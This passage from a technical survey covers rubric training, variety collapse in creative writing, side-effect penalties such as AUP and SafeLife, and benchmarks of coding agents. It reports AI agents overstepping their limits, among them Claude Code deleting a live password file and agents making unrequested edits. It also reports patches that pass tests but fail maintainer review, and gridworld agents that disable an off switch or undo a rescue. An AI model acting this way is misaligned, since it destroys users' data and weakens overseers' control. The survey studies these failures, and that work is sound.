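Here $n$ is the number of pieces in the group, $k$ the number that break a constraint, $r_{\max}$ the highest writing score among those $k$, $\sum_i r_i$ the sum of all the scores, and $\gamma$ how far below the average a piece that breaks a constraint must score. In the paper's example, three pieces have a total score of 19, and one breaks a constraint but scores 8. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty is $(24+3-19)/2=4$. This lowers that piece's score to 4 and the group's average to 5, so training makes such pieces less common however good their prose is. Among pieces that obey the constraints, the writing score alone determines the order.

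Human raters also compared the trained models' work on 200 of the tasks. They preferred RLMR to the writing-only model in 45.5% of pairs and to the averaged-reward model in 33.5%; the rest were ties or losses. Because the raters compared only trained models, the results don't show whether readers would prefer the original model. The rating guidelines mention originality only in describing the top mark for content. None of these studies had professional writers compare stories from before and after rubric training, which would be a proper test.

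Huang and colleagues found a similar conflict between two kinds of rubric, which they call a seesaw effect. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two instruction-following tests, by 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points. Mixing both kinds in one run often reduced overall performance, so the team trained on constraints first and on creative tasks afterward. The final model gained 6.2 points on EQ-Bench3 and 4.5 on Collie but lost 1.9 on IFEval. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also found this model weaker than its base model on IFEval and IFBench.

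The paper's creative rubrics are much broader than a list of facts to mention. One asks for a plain style, with short sentences, restrained emotion and no clichés. In the paper's own sample, the base model was asked when it had felt most alive and replied that it has no personal experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, including "a symphony of ache" and a mountain that answers back. This is hardly the plain style the rubric asks for. The memory is also invented, and the rubric has no criterion for truth, although it has one for authenticity of voice.

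### Measuring coherence, originality and variety

Researchers usually measure the coherence of a single piece by asking a person or a model to rate how well its parts fit together. Such judges should at least pass the scrambled-story test. Smoothness, or how evenly a story moves from topic to topic, is a poor substitute for these ratings. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it sentence by sentence. Human stories dwell on one topic and then jump to another. A model's story can be dull because it moves in equal steps, even if it is perfectly coherent.

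A single piece can also be original, but only relative to what other people or models would have written. One proxy for this is surprise, measured as how improbable each token is, on average, under a reader model. This is the average likelihood from the constraint experiments with the sign reversed, and it is just as ambiguous, because nonsense is as surprising as invention. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories without the prompt, the one-word story "Silence" looked highly unpredictable because the reader model had no earlier text to predict it from. With the prompt included, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising than the base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising.

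Variety is a property of a set of pieces. The simplest measure turns each story into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between all pairs. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different stories. If $K$ is the table of similarities among $n$ stories and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

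Four identical stories score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. If the four are two pairs of identical stories, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 2.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes sameness within one model's output from sameness between different models' outputs. The measures above cover only the first. Someone who asks three different chatbots for a story can still get three versions of the same idea.

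### Why scoring one story at a time cannot reward variety

Suppose two models each write four stories about a lighthouse. In all of the first model's stories, a keeper finds a letter from someone who has died. The second model writes that story once. Its other three are about a town that votes to sell its lighthouse, a ship's cook who mistakes the moon for the lamp, and an inspector who counts the stairs and gets a different number each time. The rubric has criteria for setting, plot and ending but none for variety across stories. All eight stories score 13 out of 15, so both models receive the same average reward of 0.87.

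Adding a criterion such as "has an original premise" would not help. The judge reads each story alone, so a model can meet the criterion with the same unusual premise every time. The limitation follows from the form of the objective. Training raises the expected reward

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes story $y$. Each story contributes its own score, whatever else the policy might have written, so a policy that always writes one top-scoring story does as well as any other.

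GRPO doesn't favor any plot when all the stories in a group get the same score, but it does when scores differ even slightly. If the letter story scores 14 out of 15 and the other three in its group score 13, its advantage is +1.73 and theirs are −0.58. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these advantages would be the same if the gap were a thousandth of a point. Over hundreds of rounds, a judge's slight preference for one plot can make that plot dominate.

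Ordinary monitoring misses this repetition. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the repeated outputs are good on the measured dimensions, so tests that score one output at a time show no problem. GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, so a developer could reward differences among them. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes methods that favor rare responses of good quality. Its own method leaves the writing model unchanged and trains a second model to give it varied starting material.

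### Where variety disappears during training

Models were losing variety before rubric training. Studies from 2024 and earlier linked the loss to learning from human preferences, and one later explanation is that the people who compare answers tend to favor familiar text. That training used no explicit list of criteria, so a trained model's repetitive stories are not in themselves evidence against rubrics.

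Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. For stories, the base model's Vendi score was 6.9. The two fully trained versions, Think and Instruct, scored about 2.6, yet a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording of Think's stories became more varied while their content became more alike, so a check for repeated phrases would have wrongly indicated an increase in diversity.

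On average across the 15 tasks, most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in average distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | Imitation of example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

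Think's imitation data came from only two teacher models, which probably explains its steep early drop in variety. Among the RL-Zero models, the one trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the one trained on code kept 88%. Instruction-following rewards were the closest of these to an explicit list of criteria. Rewarding tasks that have a single right answer can narrow a model more sharply. On school mathematics, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed a further 37% of the base model's variety.

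These figures don't show that training against rubrics preserves variety, because the RL-Zero models were never trained on a reward for stories. They kept their variety but didn't learn to write better, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training against story rubrics might reduce variety more.

*Narrative Flattening* also leaves the cause uncertain. Li and colleagues had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, along with two sets of amateur fiction. The unevenness of topic changes was 8.0% below the human level for the base model, 15.1% below after imitation training and 22.2% below at the end of training. Conflict, surprise and curiosity gave way to neutral emotion, and differences in style between the three sources shrank by over 90%. The gap between model and human writing was largest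 for the professional fiction. The team says the design can't identify which data or rewards were responsible, and the way they prompted the model also changed between the base and imitation-trained versions.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that lists of criteria have a special effect on variety. It derives the decline in variety from training on a single score per answer, under both GRPO and direct preference optimization. On that account, a rubric would narrow a model's output for the same reason that an overall preference score does. The fall in prose quality under RLMR's constraint-only reward is different, because training with other rewards on the same requests improved the prose.

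Hou and colleagues come closest to measuring variety under a writing rubric. Their method shows the model the criteria it keeps missing, then trains it on the better answers that result. In their creative-writing evaluation, this method produced 5.8% more variety than standard rubric training. Because both models were trained with rubrics, the result doesn't show whether the rubric itself reduces variety. Testing that would require training two copies of one model on the same story prompts, one against a rubric and the other against an overall preference score, then comparing sets of stories from both with sets from the starting model.

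## Side effects of agents: from simulated worlds to software

Padding and clichés are faults in the answer itself, but AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on their surroundings, can also damage things that have no part in the result. Researchers worked on this problem years before rubric training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption.

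These changes are called negative side effects. A reward that covers only one aspect of the surroundings gives the agent no reason to spare the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. Most disruptions are likely to be bad, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This suggests a general remedy of penalizing change itself, without naming the things to protect. In a rubric, the penalty would be a single absence-based criterion covering everything the list leaves out, but change is difficult to define.

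### Two measures of change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because a large enough reward can outweigh it. An agent asked for an omelette can still break the eggs it needs, but saving a few seconds isn't worth the penalty for walking into a vase.

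One simple choice for $d$ is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how much of the world the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

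The sum covers all possible states $x$ in the set $\mathcal S$. In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, $R(s;x)$ is smaller for states that take longer to reach.

For example, an agent in a small invented room starts in the top left square and earns 10 points for reaching the goal, minus 1 point per step.

| Left | Middle | Right |
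|---|---|---|
| agent | vase | goal |
| empty | empty | empty |

The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 8. The detour through the bottom row takes four steps and scores 6, so without a penalty the agent breaks the vase.

The room has 11 possible states. The agent can be in any of five squares while the vase is intact, or in any of six once the vase is broken. Breaking the vase reduces the number of states the agent can reach from 11 to six, so $d_{RR}=5/11$, or about 0.45. For the detour, $d_{RR}$ is zero because the agent can always walk back. With $\beta=5$ and each change penalized once, the direct route now scores 5.7 and the detour still scores 6.

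The penalty grows with each vase the agent breaks, but by less each time. If we count only which vases are intact, the first breakage puts half of all arrangements out of reach, the second another quarter, and the tenth about 0.1%, so an agent that has already broken nine vases would face almost no penalty for breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could help, but someone would have to choose or learn the weights.

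Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In their method, called AUP, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most reward of that kind it could collect in the long run if it took action $a$ now. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

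$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets its overall size.

Take the same room with two auxiliary goals. One pays a point per step while the vase is intact, and the other pays a point per step while the agent is in the bottom left square. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point at every step forever is worth 10. The first step then works out as follows:

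| First step | Value for the vase goal | Value for the corner goal | Total change | Change divided by 18.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, breaking the vase | 1 | 7.29 | 9.81 | 0.54 |
| Down | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The penalties over the whole route total 0.64 for the direct path and 0.18 for the detour, before multiplying by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$, the direct path scores 4.8 and the detour scores 5.1, so the agent again takes the detour.

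The step down carries a small penalty even though it makes the corner goal easier to achieve, because Turner and colleagues penalize gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, since doing so lets it achieve far more than an agent that is about to be turned off. In their experiments, a version that penalized only losses did disable the switch.

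The example depends on the vase goal, and including that goal amounts to listing the vase. But Turner and colleagues chose their auxiliary functions at random, and in a box-pushing test five were enough. Their explanation is that the same irreversible damage interferes with many different goals, probably including the one the designer failed to specify.

### The choice of baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can create new side effects. Krakovna and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the starting state, in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish. But nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so agents trained with either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt.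 They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behavior, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that was carrying it to destruction. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, undoing the rescue. Some versions that penalized only irreversible losses avoided this, because picking up a vase is reversible.

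The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. But placing a vase on the belt does no immediate harm, so the comparison must project both options forward until the vase falls. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might judge it least disruptive to take its hands off the wheel.

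| Baseline | Compares the present with | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began | blocks changes made by other people or by nature |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | rewards undoing the task's own benefits |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped its last action | misses delayed effects without a forecast, and fails where stopping is harmful |

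Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. Only the full version of AUP, with stepwise inaction and a penalty on gains as well as losses, got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses, failed the shutdown test and the vase rescue. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with AUP's two design choices, so those choices probably mattered more than the measure itself. The worlds were tiny, and the successful agent planned with a perfect model of each action's effects. A version without such a model failed the shutdown test. One of the five worlds, in which the agent can push a box irretrievably into a corner, came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an earlier set of test environments.

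### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test these ideas in a more complicated world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for leaving nearby green patterns alone, and many of these fall apart when disturbed.

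Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent. They use the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how much material someone would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. They keep this score out of training because penalizing damage to green cells directly would just add them to the list of training criteria.

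They trained agents with and without a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and tested them on 100 levels per task. They report performance and side effects as shares of the maximum possible.

| Task | Penalty weight | Performance | Effects on green patterns | Effects on yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static world | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
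| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, static world | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Remove patterns, changing world | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

In the static worlds, the penalty reduced side effects but also lowered performance. The changing world contained spawners, cells that keep producing new yellow life. Each new yellow cell counted as a deviation from the starting state, so the agents destroyed the spawners, much as the restaurant agents removed the sushi.

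When SafeLife agents were trained on the task reward alone, their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early on, as they stopped wandering and concentrated on their goals. After that, they got better at the task without getting any safer. Training in SafeLife therefore neglected an unlisted quality without making it worse, whereas in the medical experiments an unlisted quality declined.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on SafeLife with only one auxiliary reward function. They had an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could get, and 3.9 million steps on the task with the AUP penalty. The table compares the results with those of an agent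 trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

Surprisingly, a nearly arbitrary number protected the green patterns and sometimes even increased reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of almost any goal. But they expected four or eight auxiliary functions to improve the results, and could not explain why they didn't. A plain penalty on change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without spawners, though it earned less reward. In tasks with spawners, it usually earned no reward.

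The agents in this comparison also trained and tested on the same eight levels, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of those without a penalty, rather than 28%. The agent also stopped moving when the penalty weight was too high, so the weight has to be set carefully. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting this weight during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

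### The listed reward as evidence of intent

An agent could also be built to allow for gaps in the listed reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt. The designer rewards it for reaching a target and staying off the grass, but leaves lava out of the reward.

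The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\eta\;\mathbb E\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for the environment $\tilde M$, and the weights $w^*$ express the true goal. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ describes a route $\xi$, for instance by counting its grass squares, and $\pi$ gives the routes the robot would take under the written reward. A higher $\eta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal, given the reward the designer wrote.

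No route in the designer's environment crosses lava, so the lava weight in $w^*$ has no effect on the formula. The robot learns nothing about lava from the written reward and has to rely on its prior beliefs. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and +10 points per lava square equally likely. The average is zero, so a robot that plans with the average would cross the lava to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights, here −10, so it goes around the lava.

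They tested this on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that followed the written reward exactly drove into lava much more often than robots that used the inference, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward depended on first classifying each square as dirt, grass or target. The robots that followed the reward exactly did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, while the others did worse because they had to find weights on the measurements that matched behavior planned on the classified squares, and estimate the uncertainty of those weights.

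The robot would also avoid anything else unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method offers less protection for things the designer saw but forgot to mention. If the designer's environment had contained vases and the written reward had led the robot to break them, the breakage would count as evidence that the designer didn't mind.

### Unrequested changes by coding agents

The side-effect problem now arises in everyday work with coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands. Standard benchmarks check whether the agent completed the task, usually by running software tests. An agent can pass while damaging something the tests do not cover.

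*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file called .env.old, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted this as a success. In all, three of the four agents tested destroyed the password file.

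Their benchmark has 500 such scenarios, each of which the agent can complete without overstepping. Before admitting a scenario, they check that a scripted cautious agent triggers fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They log the agent's commands and internal file edits, and count any unauthorized change or unauthorized reading of sensitive data. Because this definition uses permission as its baseline, they don't have to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

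Agents overstepped more often when the prompt lacked an explicit list of what they were allowed to touch. In a paired test, Claude Code never overstepped with the list, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. In the full benchmark, removing the list raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that could be compared. Users rarely write such a list, so a test that includes one will underestimate the problem.

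The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which act more freely by default, did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, a difference its training cannot explain. The scenarios are designed to provoke overstepping, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

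Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, used more routine tasks, about 7,400 of them, such as writing a missing function or moving one to another file. They compared each project before and after the agent's work, and a model judge checked the logs for needless changes to the computer's setup. These are some of their results on writing functions, as percentages of tasks:

| Agent and model | Changed the function's description | Created an unrequested file | Changed an unrelated file | Changed the setup needlessly | Failed the task |
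|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.5 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 59.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 18.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 |

Changes to the description were by far the most common with GPT-5, though many of them may be harmless rewording. Claude Code failed the fewest tasks but changed the setup most often, so task success is a poor measure of this kind of restraint. Files were at greater risk when the task was to move or delete something. On those tasks, smolagents and OpenHands deleted files they should have kept in 8% to 24% of cases, depending on the model.

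Do and colleagues argue that solving this takes better tools as well as better prompts. Their toolkit, which adds guidelines and special-purpose tools, reduced misbehavior by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands, and the agents completed more tasks. AUP likewise reduced side effects in some SafeLife tasks without hurting task performance.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares the extent of agents' changes with that of the reference solution. Larger Claude configurations matched the reference extent more often, while Qwen agents frequently exceeded it even when they solved the task. Some benchmarks now score this excess directly. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes one from the company Cognition, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the grading criteria. A solution can fail solely because it exceeds the scope limits.

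### Patches that pass the tests

A patch, or proposed change to a program, can do exactly what the user asked and still be unusable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human review in two studies. In one, *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge into the project.

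All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. Apart from core functionality, passing patches had about as many faults as failing ones, though four patches are too few to establish a pattern.

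The second study was larger, and its reviewers were the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes for real software issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

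They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than test scores, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

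METR made some allowances for the models, removing leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. But each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR does not claim that the models could not meet the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, since tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions.

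Both studies show a gap between the listed criteria and everything maintainers want. They don't show that training caused it, because neither compares a model before and after training on such tests. Differences between models suggest that unlisted qualities can improve. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the progress was in code quality, which the tests do not measure. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality.

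### A "do nothing" baseline for written answers

If a coding agent does nothing, the project stays as it was, so a program can list every line the agent changed. Judgment is needed only to decide which of those changes the task required. For a written answer, doing nothing would literally mean an empty reply. Every useful answer differs from an empty reply, so a penalty for that difference would mostly measure length and would favor one-word replies such as "config".

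Reachability doesn't transfer well either. Almost any later conversation can still be reached after an answer, because the user can discard it and the model can correct it. The irreversible harm from bad advice about a carbon monoxide alarm happens in the user's house, and no measure of the text covers that.

A more practical baseline is what the model would have written before training. KL penalties and CALIF both use it. But it shares the starting-state baseline's main fault of penalizing wanted changes along with unwanted ones. In the medical experiments, the only KL penalty strong enough to protect appropriateness by itself also prevented most of the gain in coverage. A stepwise version would compare the model with itself one update earlier. Answers could then grow from 350 words to 950 over hundreds of updates with little penalty, because each new length would become the next baseline.

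Following attainable utility, a developer could score both answers on many other qualities and penalize the differences. Random goals worked in the gridworlds because damage interfered with many goals at once. But the qualities of a text don't always rise and fall together. In the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained, completeness rose while conciseness fell, so a penalty on changes in a randomly chosen quality might miss the damage or discourage the improvement. A theorem addresses holding unmentioned attributes constant, but to apply it to text, a developer would first have to decide which attributes to measure.

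Inverse reward design needs no baseline answer. If a rubric's author had seen only answers of about 150 words, the lack of a length criterion would be weak evidence of whether 900 words are acceptable. A cautious model would keep to lengths the author had probably considered. In fiction, the same caution would make it avoid original stories, since those are unlike anything the author had seen.

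## Incentive pay and incomplete contracts: the economic theory and British family doctors

Employers have much the same difficulty as people who write rubrics, because they can base pay only on what they can measure. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as an employee, but can observe only part of the agent's work. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts for someone else, not an AI agent.) Most early models gave the agent a single task and predicted far more performance pay than real employers use. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained the discrepancy with a model in which the agent has several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure.

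Their leading example was a dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills that the tests covered.

### Dividing effort between two tasks

An invented case with simple numbers shows how the model works. A teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week on test practice and $t_2$ hours preparing discussions and writing exercises. The school can measure only the results of the test practice, and it pays a bonus of $\alpha$ per hour's worth on top of a fixed salary. The teacher enjoys both kinds of work up to a point, then tires. The personal cost of the work, net of the enjoyment, is

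$$C(t_1,t_2)=\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2+\tfrac12t_1t_2-3(t_1+t_2).$$

The last term is the enjoyment. The squares mean each hour on a task is more tiring than the one before. The product $\tfrac12t_1t_2$ means an hour on either task also makes the next hour on the other more tiring, so the two tasks compete.

The teacher chooses the hours that maximize $\alpha t_1-C$. At the best choice, one more hour of test practice would cost exactly the bonus, and one more hour of discussion work would cost exactly nothing:

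$$t_1+\tfrac12t_2-3=\alpha,\qquad t_2+\tfrac12t_1-3=0.$$

Solving these gives $t_1=2+\tfrac43\alpha$ and $t_2=2-\tfrac23\alpha$. Suppose also that an hour of test practice is worth 1 to the school and an hour of discussion work is worth 2.

| Bonus rate | Hours of test practice | Hours of discussion work | Value to the school | Teacher's net cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −6 | 12 |
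| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | −4.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The bonus triples test practice, which is measured, and eliminates discussions, which are not. Nobody has penalized discussions, but a teacher who has already spent six hours on test practice is too tired to enjoy them. The school gains nothing overall and has to pay for the teacher's longer hours. The best bonus in this example is zero, even though the measurement is perfect.

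Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus in general:

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of a little extra measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little extra unmeasured work. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and $C_{12}$ measures how much more tiring each task becomes when the agent works more on the other. $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. In the teacher's case $C_{12}$ is ½ and both $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are 1, so the numerator is $1-2\times\tfrac12=0$. If discussion work were worth 3 an hour, the formula would give −0.5, a fine for good test results. A teacher could avoid the fine by letting scores drop, so the school would do better with no incentive.

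The effect is more drastic if the agent cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. For example, a builder might be content to work ten hours for a fixed price and split them however the homeowner asks. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the homeowner adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the builder will spend all ten hours on speed because each hour spent that way pays more. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed price is the best contract even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

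The theory fits some common practices. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often check quality carefully. American fast-food chains typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no bonus for sales or profit, but let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value, so has a reason not to run it down for short-term gain. An employer can also protect unmeasured work by splitting jobs, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary.

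### When stronger pay helps the unmeasured task

All this depends on the two tasks competing. If work on one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus increases work on both. Marking practice tests might show a teacher which students struggle with reading, and so make writing exercises quicker to prepare. Only the strength and direction of this effect vary across the table, apart from the enjoyment term, which is adjusted so that the teacher always starts at two hours on each task.

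| Effect of one task on the other | Discussion hours at a bonus of 0, 1.5 and 3 | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| More tiring ($C_{12}=½$) | 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| None ($C_{12}=0$) | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Easier ($C_{12}=-½$) | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |

A fixed wage works in these examples only because the teacher is motivated to do some good work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume. A teacher who enjoyed neither task would spend no time on test practice or discussions under a fixed salary, so a bonus would add test practice without reducing discussions. The case against performance pay is therefore strongest for people who already do valuable work without extra pay. The model leaves out the common worry that paying people by results weakens their intrinsic motivation.

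### Savings that lower quality, and terms left open

The teacher's discussions suffer because the effort goes elsewhere. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) analyze a different problem, in which the action that earns the money directly lowers quality. They ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a private company. Whoever runs the prison can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs that also lower quality, and no contract can specify either in advance.

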